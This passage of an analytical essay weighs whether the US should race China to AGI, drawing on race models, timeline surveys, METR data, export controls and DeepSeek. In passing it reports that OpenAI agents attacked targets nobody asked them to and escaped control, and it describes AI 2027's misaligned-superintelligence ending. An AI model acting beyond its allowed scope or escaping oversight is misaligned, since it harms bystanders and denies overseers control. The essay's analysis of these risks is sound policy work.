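Amodei answered in the ChinaTalk interview that Western companies are all subject to the same laws, so each can know that the others are taking the same precautions. He saw the relationship between the United States and China as closer to anarchy. His plan therefore needs domestic regulation as much as export controls. In his January 2026 essay, he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both.

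Domestic law would not apply to developers in other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several led by people who dismissed safety concerns. Anthropic considers China the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories at the frontier, so most of these programmes are not yet serious competitors.

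A pause might shrink the American lead less than these calculations suggest. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close partly by copying American models. If so, they would have less to copy during a pause and would probably slow down as they caught up. American laboratories may also do little to widen the lead by speeding up, because the copies improve along with the originals.

The value of the time depends on what researchers can do with it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) mathematically models two companies choosing how fast to develop a technology. The technology's capability has a safety threshold that rises steadily, but more slowly than capability can. Suppose capability advances by one unit a month at full speed and the threshold by half a unit. After a year of racing, the leader is six units past the threshold. A six-month pause closes half the gap, and a year-long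 pause closes all of it. In the model, faster safety research makes it easier for both companies to keep to a slower pace, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

In September 2026 Amodei thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they led. With a lead of several months, democracies would have to gain most of that time by first widening their lead or by persuading China to slow down too.

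All of this assumes that the leader wants to use its lead for safety. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, doubted in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that most developers do. He rejected the common view that they all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, a bigger lead would not by itself make them more careful, and the case for a democratic lead would depend on which developer is ahead.

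### Hostility and the size of the lead

The race model gives another reason to doubt that a bigger lead is always safer. In the model, a leader's safety is Δ/*e*, its lead divided by its rival's enmity, so safety falls if enmity grows proportionally more than the lead.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
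| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

Widening the lead by half cuts the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 25 percent. If the policies that widen it also raise enmity by half, the whole gain disappears. If they raise enmity without widening the lead, everyone is worse off. Export controls could have any of these effects, depending on how well they work and how much China resents them.

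The second premise of the case for a democratic lead, that a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, puts American enmity, *e*, close to 1. When the United States is ahead, though, its safety depends on how Chinese leaders feel about an American victory, because the second team decides whether to take a desperate risk. Americans' fear of China makes an American lead more dangerous only if Chinese leaders come to feel the same about the United States.

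The entente's carrot can lower enmity (*e*). In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack add to the race model a profit-sharing pledge of the kind Bostrom suggested, and find that it has the same effect on safety as reducing enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the winner pledges half of the prize to causes the losers mostly like, so they consider this half only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls to 0.5, and a leader that is 0.45 ahead can raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.9.

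The losers have to believe the pledge and want what the winner is offering. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break the pledge. Medicines and economic growth might also appeal to the Chinese public without reassuring leaders who expect to lose power.

In the model, a hostile rival can respond only by cutting its own precautions, but a real rival can also attack. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report in which China moves against Taiwan or disrupts American AI projects before the advantage becomes permanent.

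### What safety rules cost

Many safety rules would use up far less of the lead than a pause would. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of such rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), looking at three examples: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

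Alexander estimated that the testing would cost about $25 million, while training a model such as GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He allowed another 1 percent for the next round of rules, which might include outside audits and a way to track where chips are.

Alexander wrote that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years. Rules that add 2 percent to training costs reduce that ratio from 10 to about 9.8. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same one to two years, such rules shorten the lead by three to six days. Alexander also cited an estimate that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the ratio to about two, which by the same conversion would shorten the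 lead by 8 to 17 months.

Alexander's figures do not cover a six-month pause, which would set the United States back 30 to 60 times as much as the rules. They are also based on its advantage in computing power, and the lead in actual models may be shorter. Even so, they greatly weaken the argument that disclosure and testing would let China win the race. Alexander thought such rules might even help the United States, since SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and tracking chips would hinder smuggling.

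Amodei had told ChinaTalk that the argument about China jumping ahead was "absolutely correct", but he did not apply it to every law. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Amodei later denied that state regulation was the real risk to American leadership in AI.

### Authoritarian control and loss of control

The second premise compares two catastrophes, which Aschenbrenner considered close in severity because AI could make a dictatorship permanent. A dictator with an army and police force of obedient machines would no longer have to fear coups or rebellions. Aschenbrenner argued that nobody knows which values are right, so people need to keep the freedom to experiment and correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would take away. He did not base his case on the superiority of American values.

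Amodei also warns of conquest. He thinks that if only one country's military had the equivalent of millions of geniuses in a data centre, a war against it would resemble one between mice and humans. Nuclear weapons might not deter such a country, because its AI might be able to find and destroy submarines. A country that fell behind might also never catch up, because of recursive self-improvement. He concludes that preventing a global totalitarian dictatorship should be among the highest priorities.

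Amodei also considers a world in which several powers have equally strong AI and none can conquer the others. Each could still repress its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An American lead would protect democracies in that case, but it wouldn't help people in China unless the democracies used it to limit what the Chinese government could do at home, which Amodei thinks a dominant coalition could do. Doing so would again give Beijing reason to fear an American victory.

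Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's warning that AI could escape human control and his treatment of the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he discusses China. This is not entirely fair, because in a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei argues that Chinese projects will run the risk of misalignment and that, even if they avoid it, they could dominate democracies militarily. But the two dangers cannot both be large, because the more likely Chinese AI is to escape control, the less likely the Chinese government is to rule the world with it.

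Amodei also worries that democracies could abuse powerful AI. Among its possible abusers, they are his second-biggest concern, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of his own industry. A government that needs very few people to run its surveillance or drones could bypass the safeguards that normally stop it from using them against its citizens. He compares AI in democratic hands to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack it. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, still called his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic".

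### When racing pays

Racing, as opposed to going more slowly, pays when

(*a*₀ − *a*₁) × *A* > (*m*₁ − *m*₀) × *M*

Here *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the chances of authoritarian dominance without and with racing, and *A* is how bad that dominance would be. The terms *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the chances of a misalignment catastrophe without and with racing, and *M* is how bad that catastrophe would be. The left side is the benefit of racing and the right side is the harm.

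Suppose that racing lowers the chance of authoritarian dominance from 20 to 10 percent but raises the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 10 to 16 percent. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the harm of a misalignment catastrophe is set at 100, racing adds 0.06 × 100 = 6 in expected harm. If authoritarian dominance is 90 percent as bad, racing also prevents 0.10 × 90 = 9, so it reduces expected harm overall. If authoritarian dominance is only half as bad, racing prevents 5 and increases expected harm overall. The two effects are equal when authoritarian dominance is 60 percent as bad as a misalignment catastrophe.

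A rival's reaction can reverse the result. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that supporters of racing see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They object that racing makes the other side more likely to race as well. If China's response halves the reduction in authoritarian dominance, from ten percentage points to five, the gain in the example falls from 9 to 4.5 and is smaller than the loss.

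Abuse of power at home also reduces the gain. If, for two of the ten percentage points, an equally bad domestic dictatorship replaces the foreign one, the gain falls from 9 to 7.2, which is still larger than the loss.

AI safety thinkers disagree most about how hard AI will be to control. An authoritarian state can dominate the world only if it builds superintelligence first and then keeps control of it. Suppose racing reduces the chance that China builds it first from 40 to 20 percent. Racing then lowers the chance of authoritarian dominance by 18 percentage points if whoever builds superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of controlling it, but by only 2 points if that chance is 10 percent. Two people who dislike the Chinese government equally can therefore disagree about whether to race.

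In his 2021 post, Karnofsky called the difficulty of alignment a key open question in choosing between caution and competition. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5 percent, while others put it above 95 percent. Karnofsky considered misalignment worse than a struggle between rival powers with advanced AI, but allowed for exceptions, such as a struggle won by people who deliberately inflict suffering.

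Amodei takes misalignment seriously enough for Anthropic to bear large costs, but rejects the pessimists' claim that AI will go wrong by default. Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety risks while AI is improving itself, but thinks a healthy lead would make them manageable. On both views, *m*₁ − *m*₀ stays small as long as the lead is wide, and both men consider authoritarian rule so bad that even modestly reducing its probability is worth a lot.

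Other writers in the community dispute how bad a future under the Chinese Communist Party would be. Some think most people might live fairly well, and that the main loss would be the moral progress a permanent one-party state would prevent. Others suspect that a party so afraid of losing power would be quicker than an American company to stop an AI it could not control. If they are right, a Chinese lead would carry less risk of misalignment than Amodei assumes.

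New evidence can change these estimates. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that the arguments for danger were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause. He said people who wanted a pause should make producing evidence of danger their "number one task", and he expected to learn a lot within a year and a half. Nineteen months later, he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

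## How shorter timelines changed the calculation

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei based his case for the controls on the expectation that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, most experts expected human-level AI much later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 that asked by what year there would be a 50 percent chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040, but 72 of the 170 responses came from people who had attended conferences on AGI. The median was 2050 among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers.

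Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, led three larger surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Respondents estimated when machines would meet a higher bar, doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) combined the 2016 answers into one forecast, which gave a 50 percent chance by 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the later surveys. The date had hardly changed by the summer of 2022, but it moved 13 years earlier between then and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

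The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a similar question in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record) by 2047.

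| Year of survey | Respondents | What AI must be able to do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 of 549 invited | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 invited | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,714 got this question | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| 2026 | At least 264 experts and superforecasters | Nearly all non-physical work, better than most professionals | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

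Only the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 asked the same question, so the table doesn't show a steady move towards earlier dates. Wording also affects the answers. In 2023, Grace's team asked some researchers for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and they gave dates 17 years away on average. Others were asked for the chance by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years. The 2026 dates also look earlier than they should, because they assume that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, a person who held all the median expert's views would expect the chance to reach 50 percent somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

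Much earlier dates came from a smaller group in and around the AI companies, and these were the people arguing about whether to race.

### AI 2027 and METR's measurements

The best-known forecast of short timelines is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes month by month how AI takes over research at a leading American company during 2027 while China steals one of the company's models and tries to catch up. In one of its two endings, the company keeps racing and a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down, regains control of its AI and eventually reaches a deal with China.

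*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that several of the scenario's writers moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. He meant AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post that Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecast that this would probably happen in 2027.

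Their main reason was a report from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their own model had put the chance of such a fast pace below 4 percent. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

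METR also measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so 27 hours would become about seven working weeks by late 2027.

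The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every alternative assumption tested. But an error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

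Performance on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on the work that matters most for recursive self-improvement, such as choosing what to research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. The newest models still did better than those of a year earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with company data on real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are a good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but a much weaker reason to return to the dates forecast in 2014.

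### From decades to years

In 2014 nobody could know who would be leading in 2040. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek did not exist yet. A six-month lead then would have been almost useless for predicting who would build AGI, so there was little point in choosing a side. This uncertainty was also why Bostrom wanted collaboration to start early.

Once AGI seemed only a few years away, people could name the likely leaders, and most had a preference between OpenAI and Google, or between the United States and China. In the 2013 race model, knowing who is ahead can be dangerous.

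Shorter timelines also made treaties look too slow. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and it was established in 1957. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb. Someone who expected AGI in 2040 could hope for a similar process, but anyone who in 2024 expected it in 2027 had less time than it had taken to set up the atomic agency alone.

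Export controls, by contrast, became more attractive, because they work quickly but wear off. Amodei's critics thought China would make its own advanced chips within 10 to 15 years, roughly 2035 to 2040. If AGI arrives after that, today's controls may have done little except push China to build a chip industry sooner. The LEAP panel's median expert gives only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), but Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028. On their forecast, the controls have a good chance of still working when they matter most.

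### Whether short timelines favour racing

Short timelines make leading more valuable, but they also make hurrying more dangerous because less time is left for safety research. Losing a few years to a race may do no harm if AGI is 30 years away, but if it is three years away, losing even one year takes away a third of the time left to learn how to control it.

This example compares these effects using invented numbers. Suppose that racing makes AGI arrive a third sooner, and that the chance of a misalignment catastrophe equals the share of the necessary safety work still unfinished when AGI arrives. A misalignment catastrophe counts as a harm of 100 and authoritarian dominance as 90. Racing lowers the chance of authoritarian dominance by 1 percentage point if AGI is 30 years away, because who leads today may not matter by then, and by 10 points if it is three years away.

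| AGI arrives without racing | AGI arrives with racing | Safety work needed | Benefit of racing | Harm of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 30 years | In 20 years | 1 year | 0.9 | 0 |
| In 30 years | In 20 years | 5 years | 0.9 | 0 |
| In 3 years | In 2 years | 1 year | 9 | 0 |
| In 3 years | In 2 years | 5 years | 9 | 20 |

Whether to race makes little difference if AGI is decades away. If it is three years away, the better choice depends on how long safety work takes. Racing is clearly worthwhile if safety takes one year of work, but clearly a mistake if it takes five, because racing then raises the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 60 percent.

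Short timelines rule out slow agreements, but not all agreements. When it is clear which companies lead, negotiators know whom to approach, and a deal among a handful of companies needs far fewer signatures than a global treaty. The quick support for Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down fits this, although supporting a slowdown in public is much easier than agreeing on its terms.

### Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner

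In the spring of 2024, Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner. Both thought AGI could arrive within about three years. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win first and negotiate afterwards. Kokotajlo and his co-authors concluded in November 2026 that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. They wrote that ideally the whole industry would pause first and an international agreement would follow, as they had proposed in *AI 2040*.

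They disagree most about how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner thought the technical problem could be solved with a healthy lead. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. In terms of the example, Aschenbrenner thinks safety needs about one year of work, while Kokotajlo thinks it needs about five.

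Both men also expect China to try to steal American models. Aschenbrenner proposed tightening security at the laboratories until a lead was safe from theft. Kokotajlo's group thinks that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. If so, speeding up brings both countries closer to superintelligence without widening the gap between them, so the leader gains no extra time to spend on safety.

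They also differ in how much they trust the American government. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the AGI effort by about 2028, and he welcomed this because he trusted its checks and balances more than those of a start-up. But even in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee of officials and company executives controls the superintelligence, and the scenario treats a power grab by such a group as a serious danger. A reader who shares that fear will see less benefit in an American victory, even if a Chinese one would be much worse.

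Finally, they differ over whether a treaty could last. Aschenbrenner thought an early treaty would fail because countries would gain too much by cheating. Kokotajlo's plan needs inspectors who can detect a secret project before the cheater gains that much. Very large data centres make detection easier than it looked in 2011, but the plan becomes riskier if AI gets cheaper to train.

How hard someone thinks alignment is probably matters most. Someone who thinks it is easy could accept either a race or a treaty, but someone who thinks it is hard has a strong reason to prefer a treaty, even one that might fail, because winning the race would probably end in disaster anyway. The worst position is to also believe that verification is impossible, since neither plan then looks likely to work.

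### What the dates leave unexplained

Shorter timelines do not seem to have been enough by themselves to make people favour racing, because support for a democratic lead did not consistently rise and fall with the forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individual forecasters and finds that they generally moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025, and earlier ones again in 2026. The case for a democratic lead became prominent in 2024, while timelines were shortening. But Amodei and Anthropic did not abandon it when timelines lengthened in 2025, and opinion moved towards slowing down when timelines shortened again in 2026.

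Shorter timelines can therefore explain why the argument about racing became urgent and shifted from general principles to chips and specific companies, but not which side people took. By the summer of 2026, people who expected AGI soon also had new evidence about the danger, including OpenAI's escaped agents, which gave them a reason to slow down that they had lacked in 2024.

The forecasts also depend partly on the policies they are used to justify. Lifland and colleagues assume in their 2027 forecast that nobody deliberately slows down much. A government that speeds up because it expects AGI soon helps make that forecast come true.

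Timelines also cannot explain why so many people saw China as the rival to beat, because a leading American company's closest competitor was usually another American company.

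## How US–China rivalry entered AI safety policy

The US government began treating China as a rival in AI before most AI safety thinkers took a position on the rivalry. In July 2017 China's cabinet published a plan to match the leading countries in AI by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's top leaders started paying close attention to AI that year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

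In 2017 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, still saw the rivalry mainly as a danger. He warned that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review that is critical of American policy.

The first American restrictions on Chinese technology companies had little to do with advanced AI. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen's testimony to a Senate hearing in December 2025, dates them to April 2018, when the US government cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers. The first Trump administration then kept China from getting extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. In 2020 it also cut off Huawei from the Taiwanese factories that made its chips. Huawei had launched an advanced AI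 chip in 2019, a year before Nvidia sold one of the same generation. Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers might now match the world's best if they had EUV machines.

### The founding of CSET

Open Philanthropy funded CSET, a Georgetown think tank, because it expected governments to act on AI eventually and wanted them to have good advice. Open Philanthropy had adopted an argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, that national-security officials confuse technological superiority with security, although superiority does nothing to prevent accidents.

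Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had ties to both national security and AI safety. He had run the research agency of the US intelligence services, sat on Schmidt's commission, and worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. Matheny moved to the White House in early 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million, bringing its total to about $102 million.

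Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* promised nonpartisan analysis from the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The founding staff included Helen Toner, who had lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI, and William Hannas, previously a leading China analyst at the CIA. CSET's first listed goal was to assess technology worldwide, particularly in countries that interested American policymakers. In practice this meant mainly China, so a funder worried about accidents and arms races had set up an institution whose readers mostly wanted information about a competitor.

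### Why chips

AI had looked hard to police in 2011, but by the late 2010s the best models needed thousands of specialised chips, which governments could count. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones, so they are easier to control than researchers, who can emigrate, or algorithms, which anyone can copy. American firms design most of the best chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines the factories need. A handful of friendly governments can therefore decide who gets the chips.

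The Cairo Review traces this idea partly to people working on AI alignment. It cites Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness and a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, whose authors included Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. The other source was Washington's growing interest in "choke point" technologies of every kind. People in China also knew chips were important. Allen quotes the line "No chip, no AI" from a 2018 report by Tsinghua University in Beijing.

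Governments can use chip controls to govern dangerous AI or to hold back a rival country. To govern dangerous AI, a government needs to know where all the large stocks of chips are, including those at home, and to impose safety conditions on anyone who uses them to train a powerful model. Foreign companies that accepted inspection could keep buying chips. A government trying to hold back a rival instead blocks chip sales to that country, whatever its companies' safety record, without restricting how its own companies use chips.

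Early on, few people had to choose between AI safety and competition with China, because both require knowing who makes, sells and owns chips. Saif Khan, a CSET analyst, told the Senate in March 2021 that export controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips. He also called for cooperation with China to build confidence and avoid races to the bottom.

The aims come into conflict over time. Access to chips is useful in a negotiation only while China needs them, and every refusal gives China another reason to make its own. Allen reports that Chinese leaders treated the ZTE case as a turning point. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time on replacing American technology, although no significant controls yet applied to YMTC. Such efforts do not always succeed, however. Allen cites a 2024 Bernstein Research analysis that found China's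 progress in each part of the chip industry depended on how difficult the technology was, rather than on how strictly other countries controlled it. China came to dominate solar cells without facing any American export controls.

### October 2022 and the dispute over responsibility

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, replacing the older goal of staying a couple of generations ahead. On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, including sales by many foreign companies that used American technology. In the published rule, the department cited China's use of supercomputers for weapons design and surveillance as its reason, not the risk that AI might escape human control.

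Several people with links to AI safety had worked on the subject:

| Person | Link to AI safety | Work on chips and China |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Future of Humanity Institute; first director of CSET | Urged Congress in 2020 to seek multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment; White House, 2021–22 |
| Carrick Flynn | Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford; CSET | Wrote recommendations on export controls for AI in February 2020 |
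| Saif Khan | CSET | Argued for chip controls in several papers; National Security Council from April 2021 |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET; later Anthropic | Led technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden |

Before 2022, Khan and Chhabra's only link to AI safety was that they had worked at a think tank with a safety-minded funder. Matheny had left the White House to run the RAND Corporation three months before the rules came out.

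Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) blamed this network for the new hostility. The socialist magazine argued that the October export controls showed every sign of CSET's direction, and that effective altruists had used their access to the White House to present AI as a new arms race. Defenders reply that much of CSET's early research debunked inflated claims about Chinese AI, because its staff thought false alarm in Washington was feeding a race. They admit the export controls fit this account less well, but some supporters saw the controls as a way to set China back without speeding up AI in the United States.

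The ZTE, EUV and Huawei measures all came before anyone from CSET held office under Biden, so effective altruists did not start the technology conflict, contrary to the broad form of Jacobin's charge. A narrower charge, that they hastened the restrictions on AI chips, is more convincing. People from CSET had argued for years that computing power was what mattered in AI, and some held senior posts when the government made AI chips themselves a target. Without them, Washington would probably have kept restricting Chinese chipmaking, but perhaps not AI chips so early. The result was also awkward for CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy, because seeking as large a lead as possible is close to the pursuit of superiority it had warned about.

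The Cairo Review says that in 2021 and 2022 the focus moved from preventing anyone from misusing AI to stopping China in particular. It argues that this shift has blocked international safety rules, which cannot work without Chinese companies. China has retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals.

### Arguments over later chips

As the US restricted chip exports to China, Nvidia designed chips that fell just below each limit. The first rules banned the H100 but allowed the H800, a weaker version for China, until the government tightened the limits in October 2023. Nvidia then sold the H20, which is less useful for training models but good at running them. The second Trump administration banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer. It also withdrew the Diffusion Framework, a Biden administration plan to control where in the world advanced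 chips could go.

The next dispute was over the H200, a much stronger chip. At the Senate hearing where Allen also spoke, Chhabra (2025), by then Anthropic's head of national security, opposed selling it to China. He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap, and he repeated Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead. Six days later President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

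People who favour selling AI chips to China argue that the sales fund American firms' research and make China less eager to build its own chip industry. Allen replies that if the United States offered China its nuclear submarines, China would buy them, take them apart and go on building its own. But submarines are weapons, whereas most buyers of AI chips want them for ordinary business, so Allen assumes much of what the two sides disagree about by making this comparison.

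### What DeepSeek changed

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model that it said had cost about $6 million to train. The following month it released R1, which was V3 with added training in step-by-step reasoning. Nvidia's share price then fell by about 17 percent. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing engineers to use chips more efficiently.

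In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written within days of R1's release, Amodei argued that the controls had become even more important. He first argued that DeepSeek had at best kept up with the usual fall in training costs. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, and he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold every year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the American models, by about a factor of two in training cost. Together, these two factors meant that a model of V3's quality should have cost about an eighth as much to train as the American models.

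He also thought DeepSeek had more chips than people supposed. It reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and the main American laboratories had only two or three times as many. Some were H20s, which were still legal, while others had probably arrived before a ban or been smuggled. He thought R1 had also benefited from its timing. Training for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, which briefly allowed several companies to match one another. He expected this to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions.

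He thought cheaper training would not reduce the need for chips, because companies put every saving into smarter models. AI better than almost all humans would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. If the controls held, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. If they failed, China would have it too, and might pull ahead militarily because of its larger industrial base.

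DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supports part of this. In July 2024 he said that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. He also said that the weaker chips forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. His statements make it hard to claim that the controls had no effect. They don't refute Brookings, though, because engineers can learn efficiency from scarcity and still be behind where they would have been with more chips.

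China has a third way to get chips, renting them abroad, which Amodei did not discuss. ServerNews' *China Bypasses US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026), a Russian trade report based on the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Renting could therefore give China access to the millions of chips that Amodei wanted to deny it, without any smuggling.

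DeepSeek's R1 was bad news for people who wanted to hold a lead and use it to work on safety. If a Chinese company was 7 to 10 months behind, as Amodei estimated, the lead left little time for that work.

### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap differ mostly because they measure different things. Anthropic's May 2026 figure of 4 percent is for a year's chip output, and it falls to 2 percent in 2027. In September, Somala and Bye (2026) reached almost the same result in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They expect Huawei to make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, with its best chip about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's. They also expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, which covers the whole period Amodei considers critical.

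*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, compares two sites instead. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the rooftop cooling units at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, and worked out how much power the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the campus's computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, or roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger.

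The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) described it as widening from 3–6 months to nine months as Washington and the American laboratories moved simultaneously against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation.

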